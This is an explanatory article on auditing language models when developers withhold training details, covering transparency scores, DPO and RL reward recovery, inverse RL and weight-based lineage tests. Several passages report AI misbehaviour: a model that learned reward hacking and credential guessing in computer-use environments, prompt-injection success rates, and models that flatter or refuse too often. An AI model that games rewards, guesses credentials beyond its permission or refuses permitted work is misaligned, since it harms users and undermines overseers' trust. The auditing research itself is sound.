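# Auditing AI Models When the Training Objective and Procedure Are Unknown

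## What is an outside auditor not told about a model's training?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models in several stages, each of which affects how the finished model behaves. An audit checks the finished model. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a recent MIT Press book's definition of an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system. Some auditors work for the developer. Others are independent, which avoids a conflict of interest but leaves them reliant on what the developer chooses to share.

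Developers seldom give an outside auditor the full details of how they trained a model: the starting weights, the architecture, the data, the loss functions or rewards, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) and the order of the stages. Many auditing methods work only if the auditor's guess about these details is roughly right.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they publish. The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, but part of the fall reflects a harder test, because the team had replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. The scores cover the flagship models of May 2025, and the companies have published newer documents for 2026.

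### The stages of training

A developer first chooses the network's layout, called its architecture, and its starting weights, the numbers that training will adjust. Most current language models are variants of the Transformer. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes it as alternating between attention layers, through which each token gathers information from other tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The starting weights are either random numbers or the weights of an earlier model. Five of the 13 companies described their architecture in detail, and seven named the models from which theirs derived. Six, including Google and OpenAI, scored no points on the indicators about the model itself, which cover basics such as size. In 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, still listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and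 methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

Pretraining follows. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights to lower the prediction error. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that in fact came next. An auditor can guess this formula without help. The data are another matter. Companies earned on average 15% of the points for data properties, and eight of the 13 earned none. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document that EU law requires, the company puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and names a single dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. The rest appears under broad headings such as technical documentation and source code. Orr (2026), in *What Training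 Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a full inventory would leave out the choices behind it, for instance which pages a crawler fetches first, or how a company judged its data suitable. An auditor who wants to rebuild the mixture needs those choices.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer requests. The later stages that shape its behaviour are called post-training. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, an influential OpenAI model from 2022, hired labellers wrote these answers. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, except that it normally counts only the answer's tokens, so the main difference is the data. Developers keep this data private. For example, OpenAI reports that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of knowledge work for GPT-6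 Astra, but does not say how many examples there were or at which stage it used them.

Preference optimisation works from judgements of better and worse. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ is

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to a frozen reference model, whose probabilities are p_ref. The reference model is normally the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from which the stage began. The DPO loss, which training minimizes, depends on the reference model, so an auditor who had every preference pair but lacked that checkpoint could not compute it. Auditors also use the term "reference model" for the model they compare a target with, which is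 ideally the same checkpoint. A related method, KTO, needs only single answers marked good or bad. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic mentions, without naming a method, crowd workers who help with "preference selection".

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own answers, and a score determines which of them become likelier. The usual aim is to maximise the average of

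r(x, y) − β log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ),

the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The reward r may come from a reward model, a second network that predicts human rankings. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, with an algorithm called PPO. It may also come from an automatic grader. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rules that checked the accuracy and format of answers, using the related algorithm GRPO and no SFT beforehand. As Türkoğlu recounts, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

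A training stage can use little compute and still change a model a great deal. SFT and PPO together took about 65 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT models, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain their predecessor, GPT-3. Yet labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. For RL, developers mainly withhold the reward model, the graders and the tasks. DeepSeek described its grading rules, but outsiders still know little about the data that made its R1 model so good at mathematics and coding, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026).

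Distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), can occur at any of these stages. OpenAI states that it did not make GPT-6 Astra by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model. Later in the same document, it states that it generated synthetic training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with unnamed specialised internal and third-party models. Both statements can be true, because a developer can train a new model on an earlier model's outputs without reusing its weights. But an auditor who read only the line headed "Model dependencies" would conclude that earlier models played no part in Astra's training. Wan and colleagues use the same heading more broadly and count a teacher as a dependency.

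Roughly half of the 13 companies disclosed their training stages and the objectives of each, fewer than in earlier editions of the index. To earn the point, a company needed only to describe clearly how a stage changed the model. Only IBM released code that others could use to train its model. Intermediate versions of models are also scarce. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* observes that developers train many iterations and may release only the last.

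### What "objective" can mean

The word "objective" causes much confusion about training. OpenAI writes that it makes synthetic data for "targeted training objectives", by which it seems to mean skills and subject areas rather than loss functions. Four things are worth distinguishing. The training objective is the loss or reward that training pushed up or down. The procedure is how the developer did this, including the algorithm, the order of the stages and when training stopped. The developer's intention is what it hoped to get. The learned objective is what the finished model actually tends to pursue.

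Anthropic reports a case in which the intended behaviour, the rewarded behaviour and the learned behaviour all differed. The stated intention was an assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants its models to have. The procedure included RL on a mix of environments in which the model operates a computer, and some of these inadvertently rewarded guessing credentials. The model learned more than credential guessing, because related reward hacking (earning reward by routes the designers did not intend) also appeared in computer-use environments that Anthropic had held out of training. Anthropic then audited every environment in the mix and removed the affected ones from future runs.

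An outsider who knew only the constitution would have expected the model not to guess credentials, and knowing the name of the RL algorithm would not have helped. An outsider who knew the reward would have had reason to suspect that the model might guess them, but could not have told how far the habit would spread. Anthropic could trace the cause because it had access to the training environments. Even so, the held-out tests measure only behaviour, and the learned objective has to be inferred from it. A model with a narrow habit of trying passwords when stuck and one that pursues reward in general could behave the same way in those tests. Inferring the training objective from a finished model is even harder, because different training procedures can produce the same behaviour.

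### Access to a model and information about it

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as output token probabilities, or permission to fine-tune the model on the auditor's own data. White-box access, which anyone who holds the weights has, is full access to activations (the intermediate values inside the network), to gradients (how a loss would change with each weight) and to fine-tuning with a loss of the auditor's choice.

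Charnock and colleagues treat information about a model as separate from access to it. Diakopoulos instead counts training procedures as part of white-box access and training data as "outside-the-box" context. Separating information from access is better for questions about training, because a developer can release a model's weights without explaining how it made them, or describe the training in detail while offering only an API, a paid connection through which customers send prompts and receive replies.

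Charnock and colleagues' scheme sorts information into training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations, but it has no entry for loss functions, rewards or the order of training stages. Even the fullest level of disclosure, which includes the composition of the datasets and controlled queries of them, omits these. An auditor could receive everything on the list and still not know what the training had rewarded. Auditors fill such gaps with assumptions, which depend on the type of audit.

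| Type of audit | What the auditor wants to know | What the auditor assumes about the training |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance test | Which earlier models the target descends from | Later training left inherited features (the fingerprint) intact, and unrelated models do not share them |
| Training-data test, such as membership inference | Whether a given text was in the training data | The models that the auditor trains for calibration (shadow models) went through much the same recipe as the target |
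| Search for hidden behaviour | Whether the model misbehaves under rare conditions | The target acquired the behaviour in much the same way as the planted-behaviour models on which researchers tried out the search |
| Interpretability | What the model's internal activations represent | The tool suits the architecture, and any earlier checkpoint in the comparison is the right one |
| Reading the chain of thought | How the model arrived at its answer | Training did not reward or penalise what the model wrote in its reasoning |

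All five also depend on the developer not having trained the model on the test itself, or on something close to it. Anthropic can check this for its own alignment tests, and says that, except where marked, they share no tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. An outsider can only hope that the model was not trained this way, and none of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

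### Two auditors

Suppose an auditor, the weights auditor, has downloaded a chat model whose developer published the weights but not how the model was trained. This auditor has full white-box access and can measure any activation or retrain the model, but lacks the data, the rewards and the checkpoint from which post-training began. This situation is fairly common. Stanford CRFM's official summary of its index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), places Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half of companies, although all three release weights.

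Many downloadable models are also modified versions of other models, and the documentation may cover only the earlier model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) grades models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, on a four-step scale from "Not disclosed" to "Disclosed: available". For a modified model, it considers only the data used for the modification. A model derived from BERT, a Google model with public training data, therefore counts as "Not disclosed" if its makers mention no data of their own.

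An auditor with access to weights is better placed with Gemma 4. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card, the release includes both pretrained and instruction-tuned variants, so the pretrained one is an obvious candidate for a reference model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) adds that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. Having the models from before and after post-training still does not reveal the steps in between.

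The API auditor can only send prompts to a commercial service and read the replies, with at most a public summary of the training, like the one for GPT-6 Astra. This auditor cannot even be sure which model produced a reply. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in coding tasks against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes. Without the dedicated defences against it, about 57% of attempts succeeded. But safety classifiers had diverted roughly 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks succeeded only on those requests, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered directly. An API auditor who missed the diversion would have attributed Opus 4.8's weakness to Fable 5.1's training.

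## Can the training objective be worked out from the finished model?

A training run takes data, a loss or reward, starting weights and a random seed, and produces new weights. The weights auditor has only the new weights and wants to work backwards to the loss or reward. This inverse problem often has no unique answer, because different inputs can produce the same output. In plain gradient descent, for example, doubling the loss and halving the learning rate (the size of each step) leaves every update unchanged. Both runs end with identical weights, so no test of the finished model can distinguish them. The data and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) are hard to recover for the same reason.

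The training objective is hard to work out when quite different losses produce models that look alike. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. On a test of school mathematics, only one variant, SimPO, differed significantly from plain DPO, and it did worse. An auditor who saw only the scores would have little chance of identifying the loss. Models with equal scores can still give different answers, however, so the losses may have caused differences that the test missed.

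### Recovering the reward from an RL run

The mathematics is clearest for RL with a penalty for leaving the reference model. For a single prompt x, training tries to maximise

Σ_y p(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) ],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Now define a new distribution

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p* into the first expression turns it into

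β log Z(x) − β KL( p ‖ p* ).

The first term does not depend on the model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is p* itself. In other words, ideal training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, solve this for the reward:

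r(x, y) = β log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. It raises or lowers the reward of every answer to that prompt equally, so it has no influence on which answers become likelier. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards which differ only by such a term have the same optimal model. An auditor therefore cannot recover it, and seldom needs to, because it cancels in any comparison of two answers A and B to the same prompt:

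r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β [ log( p(A|x) / p_ref(A|x) ) − log( p(B|x) / p_ref(B|x) ) ].

The auditor needs the trained model, the reference model and β to compute this. A wrong β is a fairly mild problem because it scales all the differences by the same factor and doesn't change their signs, but a wrong reference model can reverse the conclusion.

Take β = 1 and a prompt with two possible answers. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The true reward difference, A minus B, is

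log(0.6/0.8) − log(0.4/0.2) ≈ −0.288 − 0.693 ≈ −0.98.

Training favoured B, even though the finished model still prefers A. Suppose an auditor lacks the reference model and assumes that it gave both answers 0.5. The calculation becomes

log(0.6/0.5) − log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.182 + 0.223 ≈ +0.41,

and the auditor concludes that training favoured A. Collecting more answers from the trained model would not help, because the auditor already has its probabilities exactly right. Nor does anything in the calculation look wrong. Whatever reference model the auditor assumes, as long as it gives every answer some probability, the formula returns a reward for which the trained model is exactly optimal. The wrong guess fits the finished model as well as the right one does.

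### What a missing reference model costs

Published tools make the same assumption as this auditor. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which presents a method for testing reward models, sets p_ref to 1 for every answer when the reference model is unavailable. This is equivalent to the 0.5/0.5 guess when comparing two answers.

Benchmarks of reward models give some idea of how much a missing reference model matters. They use a DPO-trained model to compute the reward that the formula implies for each of two answers, then check whether the answer labelled as better gets the higher reward. In *RewardBench* (2024), leaving out the reference model lowered the average score of 14 such models by between 4.5 and 18 points. Using a similar but different base model as the reference lowered accuracy to about the level of random guessing, so a plausible substitute seems to have done more harm than no reference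 at all. *RewardBench* also reports that the makers of some models, including Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models, state only that they used DPO and do not clearly document the reference model.

*RM-Bench* (2024) reports similar results. It tested four DPO models that were trained on different preference datasets but shared a known reference model. Accuracy was 57.5% to 62.1% with the reference model and 44.6% to 54.4% without it (guessing would give 50%). Both benchmarks measure agreement with their own labels, which need not match the preferences in a model's training data, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much of the training reward an auditor would lose without the reference model.

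*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses the same formula to score the individual steps of a solution, but with a different result. When the researchers built their scorer from a strong model that had already been through preference training, such as Llama-3.1-Instruct, removing the reference model reduced accuracy little or not at all. The reference model evidently matters more in some cases than in others, but an auditor without it cannot run the comparison that would show which case applies.

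Even with the right reference model, the recovered reward may not be exact, because the formula describes a model that has reached the optimum. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) compares DPO models with ordinary reward models trained on the same summarisation preferences in the same order. The reward implied by DPO predicted held-out preferences less well than the ordinary reward models did, at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds.

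Some developers also leave out the penalty, as Li did for GRPO, and the derivation then no longer applies. Without a penalty, the ideal model gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, so its probabilities show which answer scored highest but not by how much. An auditor who does not know whether there was a penalty does not know whether the formula applies.

A further difficulty comes from training in stages. An auditor of Gemma 4 could use its pretrained variant as the reference. But suppose that SFT came between pretraining and RL. Then

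log( p / p_pre ) = log( p / p_SFT ) + log( p_SFT / p_pre ),

where p_pre is the pretrained model and p_SFT the checkpoint after SFT. Only the first term on the right comes from the RL stage. The second reflects what the model learned from imitating examples, and the auditor has no way to separate the two without the middle checkpoint. The formula would return a "reward" even if the developer had used no RL at all.

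### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL). Researchers have long known that the same behaviour can fit more than one reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any observations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell partly characterised this ambiguity in 2000 for agents that act optimally. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues extended their work to several other kinds of agent and data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They call a reward partially identifiable when even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set of candidates, and they work out what that set contains.

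The behavior of an agent that always takes the best action is consistent with a very large set of rewards, namely every reward under which the same actions remain best. The set is smaller for an agent that chooses at random but takes better actions more often, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. The model trained with a penalty in the example above is of this second kind. Anyone with the right reference and β can calculate the size of the reward difference from its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the model always answered B, they could tell only that B scored higher.

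Two kinds of ambiguity remain even for these noisier agents. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards. The agent receives a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so the best behaviour stays the same. For a language model, each state is a partial answer and each move adds a token. If there is no discounting, the added terms cancel over a whole answer except for one that depends on the prompt, the same kind of term that the derivation could not recover. Shaping can also move reward from one token to another, so an auditor cannot tell whether a grader gave credit for a compliment as soon as it appeared or only when the answer was complete.

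The other ambiguity arises when an action can have several outcomes, because reward can then shift between them as long as the average stays the same. This hardly matters for plain text, where adding a token always has the same result, but it could matter for a model that operates a computer. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards depend on the outcome and not just on the action, a reward inferred in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another where the same actions lead to different outcomes. An auditor who inferred a reward from an agent's behaviour in a test environment would have no guarantee that it held on a customer's machine.

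These results describe the best case, because they assume unlimited data and an agent that behaves as the method supposes. Skalse and colleagues consider it unlikely that an agent would behave exactly that way in practice.

### Inverse RL on language models

Several groups have nonetheless tried inverse RL on language models, usually by training a model on a known reward and then seeing how much of that reward they could recover. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then set the classifier aside and trained a new reward model to score non-toxic outputs from after RL above toxic outputs from before it. They trained only a single linear layer of this reward model, on top of a frozen network.

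The recovered reward sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, slightly better than the original classifier. A perfect copy of the original reward would have scored the same as the original, so the accuracy does not show how closely the recovered reward matched the one used in training. It does show that the method learned to detect toxicity, though the researchers had chosen the examples with toxicity in mind.

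Retraining with the recovered reward gave more direct evidence that it was useful. With the original reward, RL had cut the smaller model's probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts from 12.38% to 6.71%. With the recovered reward, it fell to 6.15%. Both rewards made little difference to the larger model, lowering its probability from 23.65% to about 22%. The team also saw the ambiguity directly when they saved a reward model after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these reward models performed similarly well but assigned different rewards, with some mostly penalising toxic text and others mostly rewarding harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits a task, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what the developer actually rewarded.

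*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a spread of possible rewards instead of a single one. The method starts with a broad guess about the weight of each feature of the text and updates it over five rounds of paired answers, one from the trained model and one from the earlier model. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the spread narrowed with each round. Uncertainty was higher for text unlike the training data, which makes it a useful warning sign. On a helpfulness task, however, the recovered reward scored the right answer higher in only about 73% of pairs, and moving from a 1-billion to an 8-billion-parameter model barely helped.

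They also showed the risk of relying on a poorly determined reward by using the first round's estimate to train a model for lower toxicity. The model learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Models trained on estimates from later rounds didn't do this, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. But the narrowing spread can also mislead, because it measures uncertainty about the reward given the earlier model and doesn't account for the chance that the auditor has the wrong earlier model. In the two-answer example, more data would only make the auditor more confident in +0.41.

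*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same group, concentrates on the pairs that a recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. The paper reports that this beats earlier inverse RL methods on a model trained to be less toxic.

The closest match so far to a known reward comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They started from an SFT version of Llama-2-7B and trained it with five different reward models. For each prompt, they collected one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model, and taught a separate network of about 98 million parameters to pick out the trained model's answer. The network's score for an answer is the recovered reward. The method needs only samples, so in principle even the API auditor could use it if they could also sample from the starting model.

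| Test of the recovered reward in *IR³* | Result across the five reward models |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the true reward (1 is perfect) | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Agreement with the true reward on which of two answers is better | 83.8% to 87.8% |
| How often GPT-4 preferred a model retrained on the recovered reward to the original (50% means no difference) | 45.8% to 49.2% |

These are good results, but they depended on plenty of data. With 5,000 pairs instead of the usual 50,000, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79. They also depended on having the right starting model, because the four comparison answers come from that model and the network learns whatever separates them from the trained model's answer. With answers from a different model, the network would learn a different reward, even though Beigi and colleagues prove that the starting model's probabilities drop out of the loss.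 They report no test with a different starting model.

In all the experiments with published details, the researchers had trained the target themselves in one known RL stage and had access to the earlier checkpoint. None of the targets had more than 8 billion parameters. Commercial models go through several training stages with many rewards, and an outside auditor usually has none of the intermediate checkpoints.

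### From the training objective to the learned objective

Even if an auditor recovered the training reward perfectly, that would not establish what the model learned to pursue. Beigi and colleagues describe their method as recovering the objective that a model has "actually internalized", but they check the result against the reward used in training. Their scores therefore measure how well they recovered the training objective. An auditor would need other evidence to determine whether the model pursues that objective or something else that earned high reward in training.

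Part of the reason is that a reward constrains a model only in situations that came up during training. In Anthropic's credential-guessing case, auditors could not have learned from the reward alone how far the behavior spread.

Another reason is that a finished model carries the effects of its earlier training stages. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to opinion surveys and controlled how many of the answers matched the majority view of one group or another, such as Democrats or Republicans. They compared five training sequences built from SFT, DPO and GRPO. When the models answered without reasoning first, all five sequences exaggerated the imbalance in the data on questions that training had covered. The order of DPO and GRPO also made a difference.

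They then took versions of Llama-3.1-8B that already leaned towards one party and trained them further on a balanced set of answers. A second round of SFT removed the lean, but DPO left most of it in place. An auditor who worked out everything about that final DPO stage would have found nothing partisan in its data or loss, even though the model was still partisan.

Models with similar preferences can also differ in how easily those preferences are overridden. Among models that leaned Republican after two stages of training, one attempt to override the preference at the time of use had a flip rate of 0.10 if the first stage had left the model neutral, and 0.02 if it had already made the model lean Republican. The earlier training therefore had an effect that the final preference did not show, and an auditor might detect it by trying to override the model's preference as well as asking for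 its opinion. Inferring a particular training history from such a difference would be much harder, because the auditor would not know the histories in advance, as Liu and colleagues did.

### When a rough answer is enough

An auditor may not need to recover the whole reward, because the question is often narrower, such as whether training rewarded flattery. Skalse and colleagues formalize this idea as ambiguity tolerance. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the auditor's question, the auditor does not need to know which reward is the true one.

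To test whether training rewarded flattery, the auditor could write pairs of answers to the same prompts, one flattering and one plain but otherwise alike, and estimate the reward difference for each pair. The prompt-only term cancels, and an unknown β affects only the size of the difference, while the auditor cares about its sign. Not knowing the reference model is still a problem, but a smaller one. In the two-answer example, any assumed reference that gives A a probability above 0.6 correctly shows that training favoured B. A guess of 0.7 would put the difference at −0.44, which is less than half the true size but has the right sign. In general, the more training changed the model's behaviour, the less accurate the assumed reference needs to be.

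Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of random errors in the reference, but not of systematic ones. For example, if the SFT data contained flattering answers, an auditor who used the pretrained model as the reference would wrongly blame the RL stage for the flattery. The auditor could still say that flattery became more likely between the two checkpoints, which would be enough for many purposes. Even this conclusion would be unsafe if the reference were an unrelated model. If the auditor only wants to know whether the model flatters people now, testing it directly is simpler and needs no reference model.

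The *IR³* experiments offer some support for asking rough questions. Beigi and colleagues split their recovered rewards into readable features and looked for the ones behind undesirable answers. In a model that had learned to write at excessive length, they found 22 such features, in groups such as needless caveats and repeated points. In a model that refused too often, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour to find these features, so it works only for problems the auditor already suspects.

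## Can the weights show which model another was built from?

Recovering a training reward requires the right reference model, but many developers do not say which model they started from. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lack this information. The API auditor has only the model's outputs, but the weights auditor can look for the parent by comparing weights, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay much closer to its parent's than to those of any unrelated model.

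### Testing whether two models started independently

The most rigorous method comes from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The method tests the null hypothesis that two models are independent, meaning that each began from its own random starting weights. Such models count as independent however they were trained, even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

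To reject this hypothesis, an auditor has to know how similar two independent models would be by chance. Retraining the first model hundreds of times from fresh random starts would answer that, at an absurd cost. Zhu and colleagues get the same information almost for free from a symmetry in the network. A feed-forward layer in a Llama-type model computes

f(x) = D( σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux ),

where G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Each hidden unit has one row in G, one row in U and one column in D. If π is a matrix that shuffles the units, then πG, πU and Dπᵀ give exactly the same output as G, U and D. The order of the units is arbitrary.

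The test assumes that the random starting weights were equally likely to have their units in any order, and that training treats all units alike. If A is the training process, θ₀ the starting weights and π a reordering of the units, then π(A(θ₀)) = A(π(θ₀)), so shuffling before training gives the same result as shuffling afterwards. Common optimisers such as Adam satisfy this, but a recipe that set each unit's learning rate by its position would not. Under these assumptions, a shuffled copy of the finished model is what training would have produced from an equally likely start, so the auditor doesn't need to know the data, the loss or the order of the training stages.

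With 999 copies, the test runs as follows:

1. Measure the similarity between the first model and the second, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle the first model's hidden units at random 999 times, and measure how similar each copy is to the second model.
3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to the second model as the real first model is. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000.

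If the models are independent, the second has no connection to the order of the first one's units, so the real model is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. If the second was fine-tuned from the first, its unit 17 usually still has much the same function as unit 17 in the parent, so shuffling destroys the similarity and the real model comes first. With independent models, the real model would come first by chance with probability 1/1,000, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.001, even when the second model is an exact duplicate of the first. If 49 copies rank level with or above the real model, the p-value is 0.05. To get a p-value below 0.001, the auditor has to make more copies.

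Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. They used 99 copies, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.01. Fine-tunes of Llama 2 such as Vicuna 1.5 and Code Llama reached that minimum when compared with Llama 2, while four models from other lineages had p-values between 0.26 and 0.98. A faster version, which needs no copies, matches the two models' hidden units by similarity and checks whether matched units tend to be in the same position in both models. Its p-values are also exact, and for all the related pairs they were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of these pairs was Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma, which was trained on at least 700 billion more tokens, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked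 model from the French company Mistral, shares ancestry with Llama 2 70B.

The tests did not wrongly link two models that had been trained separately on the same dataset. Both were 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, but they started from different random weights and were given the data in different orders. They were compared at four points in training using four statistics. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable because about one in 20 should fall below 0.05 by chance.

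### When the architecture has changed

The exact tests only work on two models with the same architecture. For other pairs, Zhu and colleagues offer a second test, which runs the same text through both models and records the outputs of G and U. It pairs hidden units in one model with those in the other twice, once using the outputs of G and once using those of U, and measures how well the two pairings agree. They agree in related models because both reflect the same inherited units, but there is no reason to expect agreement in unrelated models.

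The result, however, is no longer an exact p-value. It behaved like one in practice, spreading almost evenly between 0 and 1 across the 141 unrelated pairs and falling to practically zero for all the related ones, but there is no proof that it will do so for other pairs. But this test can show which parts of one model came from which parts of another. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning (cutting parts out of) Llama 3.1-8B. By comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other, the team identified which layers of the larger model Meta had probably kept.

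### How fingerprints hold up

Most other methods compare fingerprints, features that a model's descendants tend to keep. They usually return a similarity score without a p-value, and the auditor picks a threshold. The simplest, PCS, joins all of a model's weights into one vector and takes the cosine of the angle between two models' vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. ICS makes a similar comparison using products of weight matrices. Other methods compare singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions and do not change when its rows are reordered.

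Activation-based methods run the same prompts through both models. REEF compares activations at a single layer, and CREF compares how activations respond along directions that represent chosen concepts. AttnDiff (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *ATTNDIFF*) changes one word so that a prompt contradicts itself or common knowledge, and records how the model's attention shifts. TrFP measures how far each layer moves the activations, relative to their size. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced TrFP and compared all six methods. The middle columns below give each method's similarity score between Llama-2-7B and three of its descendants. The last column, from a separate comparison across seven model families, gives the share of unrelated pairs that scored at least 0.5, the threshold for declaring two models related.

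| Fingerprint | Vicuna 1.5 (370 million further tokens) | Llemma (700 billion further tokens) | Sheared-LLaMA (pruned to 1.3 billion parameters) | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS (weights) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0% |
| ICS (products of weights) | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0% |
| REEF (activations) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 100% |
| CREF (activations) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 97.9% |
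| AttnDiff (attention) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 71.4% |
| TrFP (movement between layers) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0% |

Long further training and pruning can both greatly weaken weight-based fingerprints. For Llemma, PCS falls by half to just above the threshold of 0.5, though unrelated pairs averaged no more than 0.03. ICS falls almost to zero, but Zhang and colleagues measured an ICS of 0.51 on nominally the same comparison, which suggests that implementation details matter a good deal.

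Structured pruning does more damage because it removes whole layers, units or attention heads. The matrices change shape and no longer line up, so PCS gives the same score as for unrelated models. Pruning that only sets individual weights to zero does much less damage, and PCS stayed around 0.96 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Even structured pruning leaves evidence of descent in the weights. Zhu and colleagues' second test found matching layers between Llama 2 and the Sheared-LLaMA models, where PCS had found no sign of a relationship.

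Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, makes models harder to compare, partly because of file formats. Tang and colleagues could not apply PCS to models in one common quantised format, and ICS was unreliable on one of the three formats they tried, while the activation-based methods remained fairly reliable. But an auditor can often convert the weights back before comparing them. In *modelDNA*, a report on a tool for checking lineage, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) did this for a version of Mistral-7B with roughly four bits per weight. The converted model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

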